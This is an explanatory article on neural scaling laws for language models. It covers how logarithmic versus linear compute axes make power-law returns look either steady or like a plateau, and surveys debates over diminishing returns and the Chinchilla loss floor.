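# Logarithmic compute axes and the misreading of power-law returns as a plateau

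## Scaling laws, logarithmic axes and three meanings of "plateau"

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are power laws with very small exponents, so the error keeps falling as developers use more computing power, but each further improvement of the same size takes much more than the last. A power law is a straight line sloping down to the right when both axes are logarithmic, but on linear axes it is a curve that drops steeply and then looks flat. Both charts appear in arguments about whether AI progress is continuing or has hit a "wall", and the two sides can disagree even when they accept the same measurements.

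### Loss, parameters and compute

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Loss* measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats per token. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69 nats; if it gave one in twenty, the loss is 3.0 nats. An average loss of 3 therefore corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about twenty equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about seven. No model can predict real text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, called the *irreducible loss*.

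*Parameters* are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Kaplan and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so this example takes about 1.4 PF-days.

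Compute varies so widely that researchers usually plot it on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. The steps from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are therefore all the same length. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres long, with GPT-4 at the right-hand end, GPT-3 is a millimetre and a half from the left edge and GPT-2 is indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis the three models are almost evenly spaced, because each used about 70 times the compute of the one before.

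A *power law* is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The area of a square is a familiar case: double the side and the area goes up fourfold, however big the square was to begin with. If loss L falls as a power of compute C, then

$$L = kC^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log L = \log k - \alpha \log C.$$

The right-hand equation is linear, so any power law appears as a straight line on a log-log chart (one where both axes are logarithmic), with the exponent as its slope.

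### The result of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, working at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, were not the first to find power laws in machine learning, but theirs is the paper from which most later talk of scaling descends. They trained language models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and recorded the loss on text that they had held back from training. For compute they found

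$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ PF-days}.$$

The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of text and splits the compute in the best way between a larger model and longer training. The matching laws for parameters and for data likewise hold only so long as nothing else is the bottleneck. All three exponents are small, and a little arithmetic shows how small:

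| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% | about 1,500 times |

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend at the upper end. They expected one eventually, because natural language is never wholly predictable. They also had no theory of why the laws hold, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

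Later work keeps the power law but qualifies it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, applies the law to the excess loss, the part above the floor, and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) place the power law's straight line between two stretches that really are flat. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, and with a great deal of data, its error approaches the floor.

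The word "scaling" covers more than these laws do. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between model size, the amount of training text drawn from a fixed mix, and the loss on held-back text of the same kind. The industry has also used "scaling" for increasing parameters or compute, improving data, adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Doing more of these things may well help, but a failure in one of them does not necessarily mean that the scaling law has failed.

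### What "plateau" can mean

People use "plateau", and its relatives "wall", "stall" and "diminishing returns", for at least three different findings.

Sometimes "plateau" means only that each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, as every power law of this kind implies. Zhao and Ren show this by differentiating the formula. The gain from one more unit of a resource X is proportional to X^−(α+1), which shrinks as X grows. With an exponent of 0.05, a lab that has multiplied its compute by ten gets about one eleventh as much from the next operation. Even tenfold increases bring a little less each time. The 2020 formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 PF-day, 2.37 at 10 and 2.11 at 100, so the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.29 nats and the second by 0.26. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, interprets the exponents in the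 same way, as a reduction of a few percent in the loss for each doubling of model or dataset size. A lab with these diminishing returns is still following the power law exactly.

It is a different finding when a new model does worse than the law predicted from earlier or smaller models. If the formula predicts 2.11 nats at 100 PF-days and the finished model comes in at 2.25, that is a departure from the law, and researchers would want to know the cause. A miss of 0.01 would mean very little, because Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02, and Zhao and Ren show that a forecast's uncertainty grows with its distance from the runs used for the fit. Anybody who claims a shortfall also needs a trustworthy law, and the published record is patchy. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling trends, found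 that 45 of them fitted a power law and that most gave too little detail for others to reproduce the result.

"Plateau" can also mean that a model's score on a test has stopped rising, or is rising too slowly to notice. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), for example, identifies a wall in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, plotted against the logarithm of compute. But test scores and loss are different quantities, and a score can stay flat while the loss keeps falling. Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss, and left open whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks.

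Their paper is also an early example of the confusion over "diminishing returns", because it uses the phrase in two senses. In the discussion, the phrase describes how all power laws behave as scale increases. In the summary of findings, it describes the smaller gains a developer gets by enlarging the model while holding the data fixed, or the other way round. Growing both together avoids the second kind of diminishing returns but not the first.

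In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes reserving the phrase for results that are "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". By this definition, a lab that pays ten times as much for an 11% lower loss has not met diminishing returns if the power law predicted an 11% reduction.

An exchange from November 2024 shows why the definition is useful. In Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner argued that language models must gain less and less from additional data. He gave the example of someone who has learned a lot of economics from ten good books, but would not even double that knowledge by reading a hundred more. He also cited a Bloomberg report that leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their newest models, which he thought fit his argument. Gwern replied in the comments that returns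 had diminished from the start, that researchers had measured how fast, and that developers had designed their models around those measurements. The rumours mattered, if at all, because they hinted at something worse than the predicted decline.

Gwern thought nobody outside the companies could tell what that something was. Training might have failed outright. A model might have trained normally but still predicted text less well than it should. It might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had been separated by roughly a hundredfold increase. It might have predicted text as well as expected without improving on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, or it might have improved on the tests without impressing its users. These possibilities have very different implications. For instance, a model with too little extra compute would disappoint people even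 if it performed exactly as the scaling law predicts. Sumner conceded that his scepticism about the pace of progress may have been correct, "but perhaps for the wrong reason".

Gwern's usage is valuable because one can check it by comparing a predicted number with a measured one. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, likewise treats predictability despite diminishing returns as the ordinary sense in which the laws are effective. But Gwern's usage leaves no word for returns that match the forecast and are too small to be worth the money.

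### Two opposite misreadings

On a log-log chart, the line's constant slope means that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. The straight line can suggest that returns are not diminishing, an impression Ord calls "deceptive". He notes that on the 2020 compute chart, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a millionfold increase in compute. He adds that if accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

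A linear compute axis can cause the opposite mistake. If the same fall from 6 to 3 is plotted on a linear axis covering the full millionfold increase, more than half of it happens within the first thousandth of the chart's width. Improvement appears to stall across nearly all the rest, and a reader who sees only this chart could honestly report that scaling had stopped working. Yet the exponent is the same along the whole curve, and no point marks a change in how the model responds to compute.

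Even people who understand the mathematics can describe the same law in seemingly opposite ways. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) reserves "wall" for a negative exponent, where more data make the error larger. Measured exponents have stayed positive, so by this standard there is no wall. The standard is extremely lenient, since even a perfectly flat curve would not count as a wall. The paper nonetheless calls growth at such exponents unsustainable. This is understandable, since even at an exponent of 0.1, twice the one for compute, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. Both descriptions are fair, because "no wall" refers to the sign of the exponent and "unsustainable" to the resources required.

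### The law, the spending and the value

In a discussion that followed his essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord distinguished three things: the scaling law itself, which relates resources to loss on text of the same kind as the training data; the yearly growth in compute used to train the leading models; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. Any one of these can falter without the others doing so.

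Nearly three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Ord thought the scaling law might well still hold without a kink. He thought that growth in spending had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase had also become less useful, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only lesser material, such as Reddit comments, to add. His main evidence was GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's training compute and which OpenAI soon withdrew. The withdrawal is evidence about the model's value, but only indirect evidence about whether its loss matched the scaling law's prediction. A company may drop a model because it costs too much to run, and Ord himself includes the cost of serving large models among the explanations.

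Loss curves also can't be used to determine whether a better model is worth its cost. Ord allows in *The Scaling Paradox* that the real-world benefits of better models may grow much faster than the technical measures do, so each improvement could still be worth a high cost. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, is more doubtful, and compares language models to airliners. Planes had been getting faster for years when Boeing developed the 747, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth what it cost. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs are rising about fivefold a year, and asks when the next language model will also not be worth its cost.

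## One power law drawn on different axes

Take a family of models whose loss is 3.00 nats per token at one unit of compute and falls with an exponent of 0.05, the value that Kaplan and colleagues measured:

$$L(C) = 3\,C^{-0.05}.$$

If we ignore the floor for now, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.891, so the loss is 2.67 at 10 units, 2.38 at 100, 2.12 at 1,000 and 1.89 at 10,000. The size of the unit doesn't affect what follows. The 2020 formula would make one unit about 0.09 PF-days, but Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

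### Slopes on four kinds of axes

Readers judge a curve by how steep it looks, and that depends on what the axes measure. Each of the two axes can be ordinary or logarithmic, which makes four possible charts. Write α for the exponent. Since a small change in ln L is dL/L, and a small change in ln C is dC/C, the four slopes follow from the power law in a line each:

$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = -\alpha, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\ln C} = -\alpha L,$$

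$$\frac{d\ln L}{dC} = -\frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dC} = -\frac{\alpha L}{C}.$$

A power law has a constant slope on a log-log chart. On a log-x chart (logarithmic compute, ordinary loss), its slope is proportional to the loss. On ordinary axes, its slope is proportional to the loss divided by the compute. The remaining chart, with logarithmic loss and ordinary compute, is rare, but it helps show which axis causes the misreading.

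| Compute | Loss | Log-log chart | Log-x chart, nats per tenfold increase | Logarithmic loss, ordinary compute | Ordinary axes, nats per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.05 | −0.345 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 2.67 | −0.05 | −0.308 | −0.005 | −0.013 |
| 100 | 2.38 | −0.05 | −0.274 | −0.0005 | −0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | −0.05 | −0.245 | −0.00005 | −0.00011 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | −0.05 | −0.218 | −0.000005 | −0.0000095 |

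From the top row to the bottom, the slope on a log-x chart shrinks by a little over a third. On ordinary axes it shrinks by a factor of nearly 16,000, and almost all of that comes from dividing by C. The loss changes by less than a factor of two over the whole range, so it hardly matters whether the loss axis is logarithmic. A log-x chart of this example is hard to tell from a log-log chart by eye, because the curve is never more than about 0.06 nats below a straight line between its ends.

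On a linear compute axis running from 1 to 10,000, the loss falls by 1.11 nats in total. About 79% of that drop, or 0.88 nats, occurs before compute reaches 1,000, which is the first tenth of the chart's width. More than half occurs in the first hundredth, and only 6% occurs in the right half.

Small exponents also make a miss hard to judge. At 1,000 units of compute, the law gives a loss of 2.12. Suppose a model's loss is 2.25, only 6% higher. The law predicts that loss at about 315 units, so the model has done no better than one trained on about a third of the compute. The statistician Warren Persons raised a similar objection to Pareto's law of incomes in 1909, pointing out that a small error in a logarithm is a much larger error in the number itself. Altmann (2024) quotes him in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* and also warns that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough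 stretch. A common rule of thumb is therefore to call a trend a power law only if it is straight over more than two orders of magnitude. The 2020 compute trend meets this standard easily, since it covers eight.

### The bend moves with the edge of the chart

On ordinary axes the curve seems to bend sharply. If we draw the chart as a square, with the curve running from the top left to the bottom right, we can define the bend as the point where the curve stops being steeper than 45 degrees. On the chart from 1 to 10,000 units, the bend is at about 960.

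Now draw the same law from 100 to 1,000,000 units. The bend is at about 96,000, and the old one at 960 sits in the steep part, squeezed against the left-hand edge. On a chart from 0.01 to 100 units the bend is at 9.6. These charts are identical apart from the numbers on the axes, because for any factor b

$$L(bC) = b^{-\alpha}L(C).$$

Increasing compute a hundredfold multiplies the loss by 0.794, whatever the starting point. Stretching the curve horizontally by a factor of 100 and multiplying its height by 0.794 therefore gives exactly the same curve. Altmann describes such a curve as having no characteristic scale.

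*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that a power law is the only probability distribution that keeps the same shape at every scale, and the same proof works for a loss curve. If L(bC) = g(b)L(C) for every b, then differentiating with respect to b and setting b to 1 gives C·L′(C) = g′(1)·L(C), whose only solutions are powers of C. Any other curve has a characteristic scale. For example, a loss that decayed exponentially and had done most of its falling by 1,000 units of compute would level off at the same place however far someone extended the chart to the right.

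This suggests a cheap check on any supposed plateau: redraw the chart with a different right-hand edge. If the bend moves along with the edge, it marks no event in training. People usually keep the left-hand edge where it was and just add the newest models on the right, in which case the match is no longer exact, but the bend still moves. Extending the chart of 1 to 10,000 units to a million shifts it from 960 to about 58,000. So whoever draws this chart, in whatever year, will find rapid progress among the old models and a flat stretch where the newest ones are. (A loss curve with a floor does have a scale of its own, so for real models the match is only approximate.)

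### When a log-x chart bends upward

Logarithmic axes can also make steady or even slowing progress look like an explosion. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, complained about this in *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (Mind Matters, March 2023). He criticized charts of test accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, in which accuracy barely moves over several tenfold increases and then shoots up. A paper with 16 coauthors, evidently *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), had used the charts as evidence of "emergence", meaning abilities that large models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) credits the 2022 paper with introducing the idea.

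Smith's counterexample was a straight line in which accuracy is 25 + 0.3X percent, where X is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1 billion parameters scores 25.3%, one with 10 billion scores 28%, and one with 100 billion scores 55%. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise, though every additional billion parameters adds the same 0.3 points. Readers objected that the line passes 100% at 250 billion parameters. In a follow-up in Mind Matters, *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, Smith replaced the line with a curve that has diminishing returns and stays below 100%. On a logarithmic axis, this curve also appeared to rise sharply somewhere past 10 billion parameters.

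So when does a curve with diminishing returns bend upward on a log-x chart? Let the score be f(x), and let u = ln x be the position along the logarithmic axis. Then

$$\frac{df}{du} = x f'(x), \qquad \frac{d^2 f}{du^2} = x\left[f'(x) + x f''(x)\right].$$

For a rising curve, the second expression is positive whenever

$$-\frac{x f''(x)}{f'(x)} < 1.$$

If the gain from one more unit of scale shrinks more slowly than 1/x, each doubling of scale adds more points than the doubling before it, even though each unit adds less than the unit before. If the gain shrinks exactly as 1/x, returns are logarithmic. Every doubling then adds the same number of points, and the chart is a straight line when drawn with a logarithmic x-axis.

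Smith's straight line meets the condition everywhere, since its second derivative is zero. A curve of the kind he describes in the follow-up is 100 − 75e^(−X/250), which starts at 25%, like the line, and initially rises at the same rate. Its ratio is X/250, so on a log-x chart it bends upward until 250 billion parameters, where accuracy is 72%, and then levels off. Accuracy rises by 2.6 points from 1 to 10 billion parameters, 22 points from 10 to 100 billion, and 49 points from 100 to 1,000 billion. On ordinary axes the curve gets flatter the whole way, so Smith is right about the geometry.

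I would put less weight on his further claim that simple extrapolation from the small models predicts the large ones perfectly.

It holds for a formula, but real scores are noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 25% by about 1.4 points either way. Someone who measured only the models with 1 and 10 billion parameters, and extended the straight line to 100 billion, would predict 55% with a standard error of about 21 points, even though nothing qualitative changes between 10 and 100 billion.

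Smith admitted in the first piece that he did not know whether his model fitted the real scores better than another would. His argument therefore leaves open whether any given ability has a threshold, but it means that an upward bend on a log-x chart is not evidence of one unless the bend also appears on a linear axis. He also accepted that both kinds of chart are sensible, because a logarithmic axis shows the effect of percentage increases, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 billion parameters may well bring a larger gain than going from 1 to 2 billion.

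The same condition applies to power-law loss. If improvement is measured as the fall in loss from 3.00, the ratio is 1 + α, or 1.05. This is just over the borderline, so progress on a log-x chart always seems to be slowing slightly. When improvement for the same five models is measured as the reciprocal of the loss, which is how Ord defines accuracy, the ratio is 1 − α, or 0.95, and progress seems to be speeding up. The reciprocal goes from 0.333 to 0.374, 0.420, 0.471 and 0.528, in steps that get larger each time. Both bends are slight, and neither resembles Smith's explosions. If a score rises sharply while the loss follows a power law this shallow, the cause must be how the test converts loss into a score.

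### Ord's "scaling paradox"

A power law has no bend to misread on a log-log chart, but its slope can be just as misleading. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Ord looks at the three famous charts from 2020 that show loss falling from one corner to the other as compute, data and parameters grow. He points out that the plotting software had clipped and rescaled the axes to make the lines run corner to corner, so their slope on the page carries no information.

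This is easy to verify. Suppose a chart has width W and height H and covers x tenfold steps of compute and y tenfold steps of loss. The line on the page then has a steepness of

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{x}{y} \cdot \frac{H}{W}.$$

If the line runs from corner to corner, y equals αx and the steepness is H/W, which depends only on the shape of the frame. An exponent of 0.5 would give the same picture as one of 0.05. To find the exponent, a reader has to look at the numbers on the axes. On the 2020 charts, as Ord notes, the loss axis covers only about half an order of magnitude while the resource axes cover many. With tenfold steps of equal length on both axes, the line in the worked example would drop one centimetre in every twenty, an angle of less than three degrees, which many people would also call a plateau.

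Ord's other argument concerns the resources needed to improve accuracy. Each halving of the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute, so the loss in the worked example reaches 1.50 at about a million units and 0.75 at about a trillion. Data and parameters scale little better, with the data required growing as the 11th power of accuracy and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of the goal, but Ord observes that the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3. He thinks the later Chinchilla curve, which is not quite straight on a log-log chart, implies slightly worse scaling. He concludes that the laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting but describe poor scaling.

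How poor the returns are depends partly on which quantity is halved. Halving the loss from 3.00 to 1.50 reduces the number of equally likely tokens by much more than half, from about 20 to 4.5. Getting from 20 options to 10 takes about 190 times the compute, and getting from 10 to 5 takes about another 1,300 times. These increases are steep and keep growing, but they are far smaller than the millionfold increase needed to halve the loss. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the loss may be a bad measure of what matters. His point was that people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei had bet on scale because of this measure, and that the returns were unimpressive by the same measure.

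### Money, value and efficiency

Ord thinks the bet on scaling succeeded largely because there was a lot of room to increase spending. An academic who saw the 2020 charts would have concluded that good performance needed a larger experiment than any computer science department had ever run, and would have looked for another approach. The pioneers of scaling saw that a company could raise the money. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested $100 million, and Ord added that they could perhaps go ten times bigger again. This explains the past well, but it is a reason for optimism only while there is still room to spend more.

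Another reply is that a model's value may grow much faster than its loss falls. At an exponent of 0.05, the 70-fold increases in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each lower the loss by only 19%, but users felt a dramatic improvement both times. Ord grants this, but adds that people would hope to notice a difference after such an increase, just as they would between a £1 wine and a £70 one.

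Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". If value were only exponential in intelligence, it would grow as some power of the resources, and spending more would keep paying off only if that power were at least one. Super-exponential value eventually grows faster than any power of the resources, so Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The logic is sound, but it depends on value being super-exponential, and the post offers no measurement of value.

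OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annual recurring revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, so revenue grew almost exactly in proportion to compute. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), commenter Ben West asked Ord whether these figures answered his worry about costs.

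Ord accepted the numbers but doubted the explanation. Taken as a scaling law, they imply an exponent very close to 1.0. He found it hard to believe that the link between compute and revenue would produce such a tidy value, since it depends on prices, competitors and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. His doubt seems justified, because any two quantities that both triple every year will give an exponent of one, whatever the cause, and there are only three years of data. Gigawatts are also a poor measure of training compute, since a company needs more machines to serve more customers even if its models never improve.

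In the interview, Ord's own test is how revenue changes when training compute increases tenfold. If revenue rises only fivefold each time, two such increases cost 100 times as much for 25 times the revenue, and investors eventually stop paying.

The remaining reply is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, distinguishes the *logical compute* in the scaling law, meaning the work a plain reference version of the model would require, from the physical burden of doing that work. The energy needed equals the logical compute divided by an efficiency that depends on chips, number formats, model architecture and software. Better efficiency reduces the energy needed for a given amount of logical compute without changing the scaling law.

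Lu then asks how fast the excess loss would fall if a developer spent the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubled β times a year. After t years, the excess loss as a fraction of its starting value is

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\beta t}-1}{\beta \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa},$$

where the bracket is the accumulated logical compute, relative to the start, and κ is the scaling exponent, which Lu sets at 0.063. With no efficiency gains, 86% of the excess loss would remain after ten years. If efficiency doubled every two years, roughly as in Moore's law, 75% would remain. With a doubling every 16 months, which is what Hernandez and Brown estimated for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, it would be 69%.

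Ord had already considered this reply. He cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. But the algorithms change only the constant in front of the power law and leave its poor exponent unchanged. On a log-log chart of loss against physical compute, the line shifts left and keeps the same slope.

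Lu and Ord do not really disagree here. A single shift helps once, but a threefold shift every year lowers the loss in the worked example by about 5% a year at constant spending. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly combines the threefold gain from algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from hardware. It finds that effective compute grows tenfold about every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. The same post summarises *The Scaling Paradox* as arguing that progress will soon hit a wall unless something new turns up. Ord's essay describes a law with no break in it, and the wall is the point where further scaling becomes unaffordable. It is uncertain whether the efficiency gains will continue. Lu argues that scaling *requires* them and says that AI has no agreed rate of improvement comparable to Moore's law.

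Efficiency gains also make charts harder to read. Suppose somebody plots the loss of each year's best model against the physical compute used to train it, assuming Epoch's growth rates and a true exponent of 0.05. Each model lies on a lower line than the last, and a fit through all of them gives an exponent of about 0.09. If algorithmic progress then stopped, new points would follow the shallower slope given by the true exponent. The chart would show a real bend, even though the relation between loss and effective compute had not changed.

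### Dates as a hidden logarithmic axis

Many charts of AI progress have a date axis instead of a compute axis. If compute multiplies by a fixed factor g every year, then after t years it is g^t times its starting value, and its logarithm has grown in proportion to t. Equal distances along the date axis therefore represent equal ratios of compute, as they would on a logarithmic compute axis, though most readers have no reason to suspect this.

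If compute grows fivefold each year, the loss in the worked example falls by about 8% a year: 3.00, 2.77, 2.55, 2.36, 2.17, 2.01. Progress is steady over time, but after five years the developer is using 3,125 times as much compute as at the start. Ord makes the same distinction when he calls progress impressive as a function of time and unimpressive as a function of resources.

The disguise lasts only as long as the growth rate does. The yearly improvement for different growth rates, with the same exponent of 0.05 throughout, is as follows:

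| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.9% | 6.0 |
| 5 times | 7.7% | 8.6 |
| 3 times | 5.3% | 12.6 |
| 2 times | 3.4% | 20.0 |

Ord estimates that growth in spending has slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, which on these figures would cut the yearly improvement by at least half. This would appear as a kink on a chart against dates, and a journalist could reasonably report that progress had slowed, but not that scaling had stopped working. If compute grew by a fixed *amount* each year, the date axis would be equivalent to a linear compute axis, and the curve would flatten early. This happens in Lu's calculation when there are no efficiency gains, with about 60% of the ten-year improvement coming in the first three years. A kink caused by slower growth in spending disappears when the same losses are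 plotted against the logarithm of compute, but one caused by a departure from the power law remains.

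## The floor under the loss and why it bends the line

The worked example has so far ignored the irreducible loss, the floor that keeps real losses above zero. A power law plus a constant is not a power law, so a plot of total loss against compute bends even on log-log axes.

### The Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the best-known formula with a floor. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and modelled the final loss as the sum of a floor and two penalties:

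$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, which should correspond to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The parameter term is the penalty for limited model size, and the data term is the penalty for limited training text. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

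The printed exponents are rounded enough to change the formula's predictions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports more precise values from comments in the original paper's source files: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, these values give a best model size of 40 billion parameters, which matches the original paper's projection from this formula. The printed values give about 32 billion. The calculations below use the unrounded values unless otherwise noted.

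If a developer increases only one resource, the other sets a higher floor. With 300 billion tokens, the data term is 0.22 nats, so no model could get below 1.91, however large. Developers were in roughly this position in 2022. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.98 for a model of GPT-3's size and data and 1.96 for one like Megatron-Turing, so using 2.7 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats before rounding. It gives 1.92 for Chinchilla, which used less compute than Megatron-Turing but had 1.4 trillion tokens. These are predictions for models trained the way DeepMind trained its own, but the same effect has been measured in other models. Zhao and Ren plot the public Pythia models' loss on a word-prediction test and find that the small models level off as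 training tokens accumulate, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving.

### One exponent for compute

To get from this formula to a law for compute, assume that the developer splits the budget in the best way. Training takes about 6ND operations, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

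At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the parameter term by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises the data term. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) carries the algebra through to the best model size, which grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The best amount of data grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With these sizes, both terms shrink at the same rate, and

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.155.$$

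The rounded exponents give 0.154. With either value, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by about 0.70, and halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives a similar exponent, 1/6, from a theory of how language models represent features, use their layers and learn during training.

### A bend without a change in the law

The rows below start with a model that has a floor of 1.69 nats and an excess loss of 0.30, which corresponds to roughly 10^23 operations by the Chinchilla formula. On Ord's compute estimates, the rows run from about a third of GPT-3's compute to about five times GPT-4's.

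| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss | Log-log slope of total loss | Log-log slope of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.99 | | | |
| 10 | 0.210 | 1.90 | 0.090 | −0.020 | −0.155 |
| 100 | 0.147 | 1.84 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 1.79 | 0.044 | −0.011 | −0.155 |

The slope of the total loss nearly halves between the first tenfold step and the last, although the same rule produced every row. The reason is that

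$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = -\gamma\,\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The slope on a log-log chart is the exponent times the share of the loss above the floor. That share is 15% in the top row and 6% in the bottom row. Subtracting the floor, 1.69, from every loss before plotting restores the straight line.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, tested this subtraction on whole training curves, not just final losses. They trained models of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict small images and chess moves, subtracted an estimated floor, and rescaled each curve so that its compute and its remaining loss both ended at one. The curves for different model sizes then matched almost exactly. On the image data, they no longer matched when the subtracted value was far from the estimated floor. The models are tiny and none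 were trained on ordinary prose, so this supports the method of subtracting a floor more than any particular floor value for language.

This bend in total loss is why Ord wrote in *The Scaling Paradox* that the Chinchilla curve meant "even worse scaling" than a power law. He is right about total loss, and could have put it more strongly. In the table, the first 10% reduction takes a thousand times the compute. Another 10% would bring the loss to 1.61, which no amount of compute can reach because it is below the floor.

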